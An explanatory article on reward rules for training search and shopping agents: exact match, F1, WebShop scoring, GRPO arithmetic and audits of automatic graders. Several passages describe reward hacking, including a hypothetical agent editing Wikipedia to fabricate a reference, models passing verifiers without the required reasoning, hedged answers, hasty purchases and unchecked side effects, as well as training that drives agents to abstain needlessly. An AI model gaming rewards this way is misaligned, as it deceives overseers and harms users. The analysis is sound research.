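# Rewards for training search and web-shopping agents: exact match, task completion and their limits

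## How search and shopping agents are trained by reward

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and then answers a question. A shopping agent searches an online shop's catalogue, opens product pages, picks options such as size or colour, and buys. Developers can train either kind of agent to imitate recordings of people doing these tasks. Increasingly they use reinforcement learning, either alone or after imitation training. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

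A short rule usually computes the reward for search and shopping agents. It checks whether the final answer matches a reference answer, or how well the purchased product fits the request. The rule takes very little compute to run, but it covers only part of what a person would want from the agent.

### One question and one purchase

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe that later studies often use as their baseline, includes the full record of a model's attempt to name the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. The reference answer is McComb, Mississippi. The model receives the question with a short instruction to reason first, put any search query between two markers, and put its final answer between two others. It writes a line of reasoning and the query "Curious fragrance information". When it writes the closing marker,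 a separate program pauses it, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and pastes the best-matching passages (three by default) into the text. The passage shown in the record names Britney Spears. The model then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It already has the information it needs, but it runs a third search, on where McComb is, before answering.

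The program extracts the answer, compares it with the reference and gives a reward of 1. This rule, called exact match, gives 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after some tidying of the text, and 0 otherwise. A second model, which Jin and colleagues trained without a search engine, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston", so it got 0. The first model's unnecessary third search did not affect its reward.

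The shopping task comes from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated shop with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. One instruction is to find white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. On the search page the agent can only type a query; on every other page it can only click a button. A human shopper searched, opened a product, went back, shortened the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened another product, selected the right size and the white cordless version, and clicked "Buy". That took eight actions and earned the full reward of 1.0. A trained agent typed 65 inches for the width, opened one product and bought it without choosing any options, which took three actions and earned 0.2. The simulator computes the score at the moment of purchase from the product's type, attributes, options and price. The agent sees only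 the text of the pages, not the list of attributes used to compute the score.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current state. For a search agent, the state is all the text so far, and the action is the next query or answer, which the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A complete attempt, from the instruction to the final answer or purchase, is a trajectory. Both examples use an outcome reward, which is a single score given at the end for the result alone. A process reward would also score steps along the way, such as whether the second query was useful.

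### The training loop

Most of the search studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or compare against it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method and applied it to mathematics problems. One round of GRPO works as follows.

The current policy makes a group of G attempts at the same task. Because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the attempts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, Jin and colleagues 5. The reward rule then scores every attempt. Next, the program turns the scores into advantages, which express how much better or worse each attempt did than the group's average:

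$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the model tries the "Curious" question five times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. If four of the five were right, each right attempt would get 0.5 and the wrong one −2. In general, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)), so an attempt with the rarer result always moves the model more.

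The last step is to update the model. For each token that the model wrote, the program divides the token's probability under the policy being updated by its probability when the attempt was made. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the model's weights to make the product larger. Tokens in the successful attempt become more probable and tokens in the failed ones less so. A clipping rule keeps each step small. With the limit of 0.2 that Jin and colleagues set, raising a favoured token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain. Many versions also subtract a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of the model. The new policy then makes fresh attempts and the round repeats, 500 times in the Search-R1 runs.

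With an outcome reward, every token in a trajectory has the same advantage. The useful second search in the "Curious" record would get as much credit as the superfluous third, and a well-chosen first query would be penalised as much as later mistakes if the attempt failed. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on. This allows credit to differ between steps, but it requires a way to grade them.

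Researchers also train search agents with two older algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the same clipped update as GRPO but takes its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward still to come. REINFORCE, the simplest of the three, weights the log-probability of each action by the reward earned, sometimes after subtracting a simple baseline, and needs neither PPO's second network nor GRPO's group of samples. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter search agent with each algorithm. Average accuracy over seven question sets was similar: 0.437 for REINFORCE, 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO. The number of searches per question differed more, averaging 1.35 with REINFORCE, 1.44 with GRPO and 1.97 with PPO.

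GRPO learns nothing from the reward when every attempt at a task earns the same reward. If all five attempts fail, the mean is 0, and so are the differences from the mean and the standard deviation. If all five succeed, the differences and the standard deviation are again 0. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every advantage is zero, the part of the objective that depends on reward is zero whatever the model's weights are, so its gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) is zero too. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, can still change the weights.

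The attempts in a group often all earn the same reward. A model that solves a question one time in ten has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of failing all five attempts in a group. If it solves the question half the time, the chance that all five get the same result is about 6%. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates, but it doesn't help when correct attempts differ in quality. If four attempts find the answer by careful searching and the fifth guesses it from memory, all five earn 1, and the update does not favor searching.

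### Text the model did not write

In a search trajectory, passages from the search engine sit among the reasoning, queries and answer that the model wrote. The model has to read these passages because its next query depends on them, but the training update should skip them. If a successful trajectory had an advantage of 2 and the program applied it to every token, it would train the model to produce passages it didn't write, such as Wikipedia text about Britney Spears. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the result nonsense gradients.

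A mask keeps inserted passages out of the loss, the quantity that training drives down. It is a list with a 1 for each token the model wrote and a 0 for each inserted token, and the program computes the loss only over tokens marked 1. When Jin and colleagues trained with PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. The 3-billion-parameter model had 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it. Masked passages can still do harm, because they remain in the context and affect what the model writes next.

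*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) narrows the rule a little, based on tests of agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models to imitate recorded sessions, and in one version the models also had to predict the terminal's output. After identical GRPO training, the smaller model's success rate on a terminal benchmark was 7.2% with the prediction training and 5.6% without it. With prediction training, the larger model did slightly worse on a single try (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when given sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%). The study did not test search agents. Its results don't conflict with masking in the reward update, which Zhang and colleagues kept, because learning to predict what a command will return differs from being rewarded for text the model did not write.

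### Why compute the reward by rule

The older way to set the reward was to ask people which answers they preferred. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing the task and about 21,500 comparisons in which a person chose between two answers. They used most of the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and used its score as the reward for PPO.

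People preferred answers from Nakano and colleagues' best system to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That system wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred this best-of-64 method to a model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-learning version. One explanation they offer for the smaller gain is that training can easily over-optimise a reward model, meaning that it finds answers which score well without being better. They also noted that because raters judged an answer by its references, training favoured references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly.

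A rule avoids much of this. It needs no raters once the reference answers exist, gives the same score to the same attempt every time, and can run on millions of trajectories. Yao and colleagues built WebShop partly to avoid the need for human feedback. Jin and colleagues did not train a reward model because of its cost and the sensitivity of large-scale training to the form of the reward, and *DAPO* cites the tendency of reward models to be hacked. But string comparison could not have graded WebGPT's long answers, so exact match limits training to questions with short, settled ones.

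Training can still exploit a reward even when no learned model computes it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, and a program checks the result. Models found outputs that passed the check without the reasoning the task was meant to require.

### Proxy rewards and three different failures

Any such score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare the proxy with a true reward, which in practice nobody can write down in full. They call the pair hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks a robot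 that cleans the attic above one that cleans both other rooms, while the owner would prefer the second robot. They also prove that if every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, no pair is unhackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every pair is therefore hackable in this sense, so hackability alone is of little use for predicting what a given agent will do.

Writing on these agents often uses "reward hacking" to mean any problem with a reward. The term tends to lump together three different problems that require different evidence.

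Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designer did not intend. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, describe it as appearing successful under the evaluation signal while violating the intended objective. Nakano and colleagues gave a hypothetical example for search, in which a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If the model happened to do this, training would probably reinforce it, though their own model, WebGPT, could not submit forms. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, counting a policy as hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a chosen starting policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. By that definition, a search agent that takes shortcuts but still serves users better than it did before training is not hacking. The broader definition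 is more useful here because few studies of search or shopping measure anything close to a true reward. Under both definitions, the measured reward rises during hacking, so the training curve looks healthy.

One can find what a reward omits by reading its rule, before any agent exists. Exact match does not measure whether the agent searched or whether the passages it found support the answer. The WebShop reward does not depend on how many products the agent compared. The cleaning robot shows why an omission differs from hacking. Suppose the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy is unhackable, meaning it never gives a higher score to the robot that the owner thinks worse. A robot with a perfect score may still leave the kitchen dirty, but it has not exploited the reward, which gave it no reason to clean there. An omission can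 make hacking possible, but finding one does not show that any agent has exploited it.

In training collapse, by contrast, the reward itself falls, sometimes to zero. Jin and colleagues saw this in long GRPO runs, while PPO stayed stable. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) identified one way it happens in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. In their run, the probability that the model gave to correct trajectories stopped rising early, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 even as the reward kept climbing. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. They attribute the collapse to the shared advantage described above. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong trajectories began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct one, so the update lowered the probability of good queries along with that of bad answers. A correction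 that blocks such falls in probability stabilised training with the reward rule unchanged, which is fair evidence that the fault lay in the update and not in the reward rule.

Xu and colleagues traced a training collapse to the reward rule. They rewarded answers by token F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. In the failing runs, the agent answered fewer and fewer questions, though its accuracy on those it answered held roughly steady. Missing and wrong answers both earned zero, so the reward did not specifically discourage missing answers. The agent was avoiding the task, but this was not reward hacking because it earned nothing by not answering. Subtracting 0.1 when the agent gave no answer, and another 0.1 when it ran no search, stopped the refusals.

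## What the reward formulas pay for

Xu and colleagues' reward treated missing and wrong answers alike, which is clear from its definition without training a model. Any reward rule can be analyzed the same way, by listing the reward for each possible ending, assigning probabilities where the agent is unsure, and comparing the averages. The arithmetic is short, and for several common rules it gives results that their designers probably did not want.

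### Comparing an answer with a reference

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines exact match (EM) for questions with a set of reference answers, where matching any one of them earns the reward. The program normalises both texts before comparing them, for instance by lowercasing them and removing punctuation. Many implementations also drop "a", "an" and "the". So "mccomb mississippi" matches "McComb, Mississippi", but "McComb" alone gets no reward unless the set includes it. "4 July 1776" also gets no reward if the only reference is "July 4, 1776".

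Token F1 gives partial credit. The program splits both texts into words and counts the words they share. Precision, P, is the fraction of the answer's words that the reference also contains, and recall, R, is the fraction of the reference's words that the answer also contains. The reward combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Word order does not matter, so the two versions of the date get the full score of 1. AgentFly's *Question Answering Rewards*, a documentation page for agent training software, describes a function that calculates the reward from this score and also reports EM, precision and recall.

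"Cover" match is the most lenient of these rules. It gives a reward of 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer, whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose the question is which of the Great Lakes is the largest, and the reference answer is "Lake Superior". The rules score six possible answers as follows.

| Answer | EM | Token F1 | Cover match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Superior | 1 | 1 | 1 |
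| Superior | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Lake Superior or Lake Huron | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| It is not Lake Superior | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Lake Huron | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the hedged answer's five words match the reference. "Lake" counts only once because the reference has it only once. Precision is therefore 2/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.57. A flat denial of the right answer happens to have the same counts, so it gets the same score.

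Cover match doesn't penalise hedging. An agent with five candidates in mind can list all five and earn a reward whenever any of them is right, so its average reward is the sum of their probabilities. Under exact match (EM), a list earns nothing, so the agent does best by giving only its most likely candidate.

F1 falls in between, and whether committing or hedging scores better depends on the wording of the candidate answers. An agent evenly torn between the two lakes should pick one. A wrong pick still scores 0.5 for the word "Lake", so committing averages 0.75 and hedging 0.57. Hedging can score better when the candidates are two-word names with no word in common. If one has a 40% chance of being right and the other 35%, committing to the likelier name averages 0.40. Writing both with "or" between them scores 0.57 in the 75% of cases where one is right, or 0.43 on average. For such names,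 hedging wins whenever the second candidate is more than three quarters as likely as the first. Leaving out the "or" raises the score for a successful hedge to 0.67, and the second candidate then needs to be only half as likely. F1 thus rewards an unsure agent for listing such names with nothing between them, which is a poor way to answer people's questions.

Wang and colleagues also apply cover match to the search results. Their recall reward is 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the text the agent retrieved, regardless of the agent's final answer. This rewards useful queries when the reference is a rare name, but a common reference such as "two" or "France" may also appear in an unrelated passage, which earns the same reward.

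### Guessing, searching and abstaining

Under exact match, an answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p. Abstaining (declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient) earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats it, even if the chance is one in a thousand. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) derives this as a special case of a more general rule, and exact-match training sharply reduced abstention in its experiments.

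EM also does not penalize searching. A further search that raises p from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 0.01 to the expected reward, and one that leaves p unchanged adds nothing. An agent that stops at the first passage that states an answer gets the same reward as one that goes on to check, if both end up right, so Yang and colleagues are not strictly correct when they write that exact-match rewards reward agents for stopping there. But if the first passage is nearly always right in the training corpus, checking barely changes p, and training does little to reinforce it.

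To make abstention worthwhile, a designer can subtract a penalty λ for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The average reward for answering is then

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

This is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty λ of 1 makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Setting λ to 0 reduces the reward to EM, with a threshold of zero. To get a threshold t, a designer can set λ = t/(1−t).

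Yang and colleagues trained with λ = 0.1, which sets the threshold at only 9%, so an agent that followed the rule perfectly would still make many bad guesses. Two other parts of their full reward also affect the choice. A right answer earns only 0.25 if the agent has not retrieved the passage that establishes it, which raises the threshold to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%.

The other part is a reward of 1 for abstaining on training questions whose evidence the researchers deleted. Leave the discount for missing evidence aside, and suppose that the agent sees a chance u that its question is one of these. Abstaining is then worth u on average instead of 0, and answering pays only if

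$$p > \frac{\lambda + u}{1+\lambda}$$

where p is the overall chance of earning credit for the answer. With u at 25% and λ at 0.1 the threshold is 32%. With no penalty at all it is still 25%, so a supply of unanswerable questions can do more to discourage guessing than a small penalty. Xu and colleagues' deduction of 0.1 for giving no answer works in the other direction, since it makes even a certainly wrong answer worth more than silence.

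### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

These thresholds assume that training maximises the average reward. GRPO uses advantages instead, and Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the group's standard deviation removes λ from the advantages in any group containing only wrong answers and abstentions.

Take a group of 8 attempts with 2 abstentions and 6 wrong answers. The rewards are 0 twice and −λ six times, so the mean is −0.75λ. Each abstention is 0.75λ above the mean and each wrong answer 0.25λ below it. The standard deviation is 0.433λ. Dividing gives

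$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0.75\lambda}{0.433\lambda} = 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-0.25\lambda}{0.433\lambda} = -0.58$$

The advantages are the same whether the penalty is 0.01 or 100. If k of G attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention gets an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong answer gets −√(k/(G−k)). Right and wrong answers would get these same values in a group with k successes. Training therefore reinforces two abstentions in a group with six wrong answers as strongly as it would reinforce two right answers in their place.

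λ matters again when the group contains a right answer. With 1 right answer, 2 abstentions and 5 wrong answers, each abstention gets −0.18 if λ is 0.1 and +0.71 if λ is 1. With a small penalty, then, groups with a right answer discourage abstaining while groups without one encourage it, and the net effect depends on how often each kind occurs.

Suppose the model gets a question right 20% of the time when it answers. With λ = 0.1 it should answer, since 20% is well above the 9% threshold. If 2 of the 8 attempts abstain, all six answers are wrong in 26% of such groups, and each abstention then gets an advantage of 1.73. In the remaining groups, abstentions get negative advantages, most of them small. Averaged over all possible outcomes, an abstention gets about +0.21, so the update pushes the model towards abstaining even though it should answer. If the program subtracts the mean without dividing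 by the standard deviation, the average is −0.09 and the update pushes the model towards answering.

Yang and colleagues skip the division for this reason. When they kept it, with λ set to 0.1, abstention on answerable questions rose to 61–79% within 50 training steps.

### What WebShop pays for a purchase

The WebShop simulator scores a purchase with one formula. In simplified notation, the rule that Yao and colleagues define is

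$$r = r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + n_{\text{price}}}{N_{\text{att}} + N_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

The instruction requires N_att attributes and N_opt options. Of these, the product has n_att attributes and the agent selected n_opt options. The term n_price is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of points available. The factor in front, r_type, ranges from 0 to 1 and lowers the reward when the product seems to be the wrong kind, since different kinds of product can meet the same requirements. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two.

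One of Yao and colleagues' instructions is to find black-and-blue sneakers for less than 90 dollars that suit rainy weather and have puffy soles. The simulator stores this as two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit, each worth one point. An agent that buys sneakers meeting every requirement except the colour earns three of the four points, for a reward of 0.75.

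If the agent keeps searching instead, with a 60% chance of finding a perfect match and a reward of 0 otherwise, it earns 0.60 on average. Buying the wrong colour earns 0.75, so it is the better choice under this reward as long as the chance of finding a perfect match is below 75%. WebShop's success rate reverses the order because it counts only purchases with the full reward of 1. Under that measure, buying the wrong colour scores 0 and searching scores 0.60 on average.

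This result assumes that the agent ends with nothing if its further search fails. If it can always go back and buy the first pair, searching on has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90, compared with 0.75 for buying at once. So the formula favours a hasty purchase only when the agent might lose the chance to buy the first pair by searching further, for example by reaching a step limit or failing to find its way back.

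Equal weights produce other odd ties. Sneakers that let in the rain, sneakers in the wrong colour and sneakers that cost 300 dollars all earn 0.75 if everything else matches. Selecting no colour earns the same as selecting the wrong one. Among products within the price limit, a cheaper one earns nothing extra. Each requirement also matters less when the list is longer. With five attributes in the instruction, a product that is wrong only in colour earns 6/7, or 0.86.

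Careless purchases can still earn some reward. Yao and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wanted a stained glass wall lamp with a bronze finish, bought the first lamp they opened and got 0.33. Another shopper did the same with a scented candle and got 0.03, which is consistent with a score of one out of three multiplied by a type score of 0.1. For a policy that has so far earned nothing, 0.33 is an improvement that training would reinforce.

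Another rule could remove much of the partial credit. *Ecom-RLVE*, a training environment for shopping assistants, computes F1 over combinations of product, variant and quantity, and adds a bonus for efficiency. If a combination counts only when all of its parts match, a single pair of sneakers in the wrong colour scores 0 on the F1 part, and continuing to search has the higher expected reward in the example. The drawback is a sparser signal, because an agent that gets nearly everything right scores the same as one that buys an unrelated product.

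### The type rule in print and in code

WebShop's appendix gives a rule for r_type that does not match the description in the surrounding text. The rule uses the noun overlap between the titles of the purchased product and the target product, from which an annotator wrote the instruction, along with a coarse and a fine category match. As printed, r_type is 0 if the titles share no nouns, 0.1 if the overlap is below 0.1, 0.5 if the overlap is above 0.2 and both categories match, and 1 in all other cases. Taken literally, this halves the reward for the closest matches but does not reduce it for a product in an unrelated category with an overlap of 0.15.

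Later descriptions reverse the third case. *AgentBench* (2023), which tests language models in eight environments including WebShop, gives 0.5 when the overlap is at most 0.2 and neither the query nor the category matches. *ExpeL* (2023), a study of agents that learn from experience, gives the same version. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a newer shopping environment that follows WebShop's implementation, lists three criteria: an identical initial search query, at least two shared levels in the category path, and a title overlap above 0.2. In the released code, the "query" is the search term Yao and colleagues used to collect the product from Amazon, so the agent's own query is not used. A product that meets any one of the criteria gets a type score of 1, unless the overlap is below 0.1.

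Logged scores agree with the code, not the printed equation. The public dataset *webshop state reward pairs* gives the intermediate values of the reward for many product pages. In one record, the instruction asks for popcorn salt and the product is a bag of kettle corn. Neither the query nor the category matches, and the title overlap is 0.125. The type score is 0.5, but the printed rule would give 1. In another record, a USB flash drive matches on both query and category, with a title overlap of 0.29. Its type score is 1, but the printed rule would give 0.5. The printed equation is almost certainly a mistake, and anyone who rebuilds the reward from the paper instead of the code will train agents on a different task.

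Even in its working form, the rule only loosely tests whether the agent bought the right kind of product. For a request for birthday-party cupcake picks in "pattern 5", the dataset gives a set of Valentine's Day toppers with hearts on them a type score of 1 and a reward of 0.75. The rule can also be too harsh. A vague request for "plug play electronics for computer components" led to an amplifier board that met half of the required attributes and the price limit. Its title shared no nouns with the target's, so its type score and reward were both 0. The agent never sees the target's title and could not have worked out from such a vague instruction which words the product's title needed to contain.

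*ExpeL* notes that the original simulator draws some prices and price limits at random when it starts, so the same purchase can pass the price test in one copy of the shop and fail it in another. The paper replaces the random draws with averages to make its runs repeatable.

### Checks on other simulated websites

Most tasks on websites are not purchases. When researchers run their own working copy of a forum, a shop or a classifieds site, a program can check the result directly, usually by inspecting the agent's answer, the URL of the page where the agent stopped, or the records in the site's database.

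Checking the answer suits tasks that require finding information, such as the price of the cheapest phone on a classifieds site. *AgentBench* uses this method for questions about a database. Its program ignores the order of items and treats "5", "5.0" and "+5" as the same number, but otherwise requires an exact match. As in the earlier arithmetic, a lucky guess earns as much as a careful lookup, and abstaining earns nothing. The check also ignores anything the agent changed while looking, so an agent could delete a row, report the right total and receive the full reward.

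For a task such as opening a particular listing, the program can compare the final page address with a reference address. This check takes little computation and is hard to pass by accident, but it works badly when the address does not reflect what is on the page. On many sites, a form has the same address whether it is blank or filled in, and a list may keep its address when a visitor sorts it by price. An agent can then earn the reward without filling in the form or sorting the list. The check also rejects some correct results, because two addresses that differ only in an irrelevant parameter can lead to the same page.

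To score a task that changes something, the reward program needs to check the stored data. Suppose the task is to find the listing for a Google Pixel phone and make an offer in a comment. The program can query the database for a comment on that listing, from the right user, with the right amount. If the agent also posted the same offer on four other listings, the query returns the same result and the agent earns the same reward, even though the user may now owe money to five sellers. A check that covers only the record the task was supposed to create doesn't penalize such side effects.

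For tasks that insert or update data, *AgentBench* computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the whole table after the agent has finished and compares it with the hash that the correct commands produce. A stray row anywhere in that table changes the hash, so the agent gets no reward, but changes to other tables have no effect. This check works only when a task has one acceptable final table. If the task is to post a comment with an offer for a phone, there are hundreds of ways to phrase it, each with a different hash, so the check would reject nearly every good attempt.

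Designers can also write several tests for a single task. In *AgentBench*'s operating-system tasks, the checking program runs a list of scripts and counts an attempt as correct only if every script finishes without an error. A designer could add a script that looks for unwanted changes to other files. But such tests only cover side effects that somebody anticipated, and a script may be unable to detect effects outside the machine, such as an email to a seller.

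### From formula to behaviour

These results concern which behaviors earn reward. Whether a model learns those behaviors depends on the training, which can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. F1 rewards an uncertain agent for answering with only a string of candidate names, but a model that never writes one never earns the extra credit. In WebShop, however, any agent that sometimes buys the first plausible product will, within a few attempts, earn the reward for buying too early.

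The abstention threshold has a similar limit. Yang and colleagues present it as the best rule for a fixed set of retrieved passages and note that it does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities after training. With λ = 0.1, the formula favours abstaining when a model has a 5% chance of being right, but a model that behaves as if its chance were 50% will answer anyway.

Agents sometimes do the opposite of what the reward formula favours. In Xu and colleagues' F1 runs, the agents answered fewer and fewer questions, even though F1 favours answering every question because a guess can get some reward and a missing answer gets none.

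## Automatic rewards compared with human judgement

Reading a reward formula shows which scoring errors are possible, but not how often they occur. To measure their frequency, researchers rescore finished attempts by hand or with a better grader and compare the two scores. A false rejection is good work scored too low, and a false acceptance is bad work scored too high. Many of these audits re-examine only attempts that an automatic check rejected, so they can count false rejections but not false acceptances.

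### Two hundred WebShop purchases

Yao and colleagues checked WebShop's automatic reward on 200 shopping trajectories by people hired online. Half came from average workers and half from the best performers, whom they called experts. The researchers scored each purchase by hand with WebShop's formula, and did not look at the automatic scores until they had finished. The main difference from automatic scoring was that near-synonyms could earn points. If the instruction specified "lightweight" and the product page had only "easy carry", they counted the attribute as met. A shopper who chose blue when cyan was requested and available still got no points for the colour.

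The average workers scored 74.9 automatically and 76.3 by hand, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.856. The experts scored 81.5 automatically and 89.9 by hand, with a correlation of 0.773. Most of the error came from synonyms and similar wording that the formula failed to match. For the experts, manual scoring raised the attribute score from 78.1 to 88.2 and the option score from 56.1 to 66.8, and left price and type unchanged. The average workers' automatic score is slightly uncertain because *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a master's thesis by one of WebShop's creators, gives it as 72.4 in one table and 74.9 in another.

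Yao and colleagues conclude that the automatic reward is a reasonably close lower bound on actual performance. Their manual check can't establish this, because its rule could only add points to the automatic score, so no manual score could be lower. For example, the Valentine's Day toppers that earned 0.75 on a request for birthday cupcake picks would probably have kept that score.

The other problem is that the people who produced the trajectories were not optimising the formula. They saw their score after each purchase, and their instructions told them to aim for a high score and look for options that matched the request almost word for word. But the instructions did not include the formula, and the score did not affect their pay. They also understood what products such as wall lamps are used for. An agent makes thousands of purchases during training and repeats whatever scored well, so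 its purchases may differ from people's in exactly the cases where the formula is wrong. Yao and colleagues scored some agents' purchases on Amazon and eBay by hand, but they used the same formula, so this did not test the formula independently.

### A more lenient WebShop reward

In late 2022 members of the team presented a second version of the reward, V2, in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*. V2 keeps the formula's structure but matches synonyms and variant spellings, such as "light weight" for "lightweight". It also searches more of the product's text. If the instruction asks for the option "organic" and the word appears only in the product's title, V2 gives a point that the original reward does not.

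On the same 200 trajectories, V2 raised the experts' score from 81.5 to 87.7, closing about three quarters of the gap to the manual score of 89.9. For average workers, Yang reports a rise from 72.4 to 74.9, against a manual score of 76.3. Some of the remaining errors occurred because V2 does not match "three" with "3". Others occurred because it looks up synonyms without context, so "blue" could be a colour or a mood.

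V2 never scored a purchase above its manual score, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't score too generously, because manual scoring could only add points. More lenient matching can also introduce new false acceptances. If a word anywhere in the product's text can earn the point, a seller who fills the title with keywords makes the product more likely to match, even if the agent chose the wrong version.

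### Correct answers that exact match rejects

In question answering, when exact match (EM) grades an answer wrongly, it has nearly always rejected a correct one. *CLEV* (2025), a study of ways to grade free-form answers, found that EM wrongly accepted between 0% and 0.7% of answers and wrongly rejected between 17.0% and 34.7%. These percentages are consistent with samples of 300 answers and seem to be shares of all answers, correct or not. If so, EM rejected an even larger share of the correct answers.

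Many of the rejected answers were right but differed from the reference in format or level of detail. How many count as right depends partly on how generous the human graders are. *CLEV* gives "British writer" as an example of an answer that differs in detail from the reference "William Shakespeare", but many people would call it wrong.

Older studies found the same one-sided errors. In *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a study of questions about images, EM agreed with human judgement in 68% of cases, and every disagreement was over an answer that EM rejected and people accepted. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers judged answers by hand and traced most of EM's failures to variations in wording. A search agent trained with EM probably has fewer correct answers rejected than these figures suggest, because it learns to write short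 answers in the expected form.

Looser matching replaces some of these errors with false acceptances. *CLEV* also tested a metric that compares numerical representations of the meanings of the answer and the reference. It wrongly accepted 2.0–13.0% of answers on the trivia set TriviaQA, and 17.7–29.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It accepted some wordy wrong answers because the extra text raised their similarity to the reference.

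### Checks on website tasks

WebArena is a widely used set of 812 tasks on working copies of several websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. It checks answers, page addresses and site data. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that WebArena and four other benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

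| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Wrongly rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 |

WorkArena, which checks the records in the software directly, had no detected errors. WebArena's errors came from matching answers. It rejected one run in which the agent had correctly identified which five of the top ten posts on a books forum recommended a single book. With only 23 WebArena runs, the benchmark's true error rate could plausibly be between 10% and 42%.

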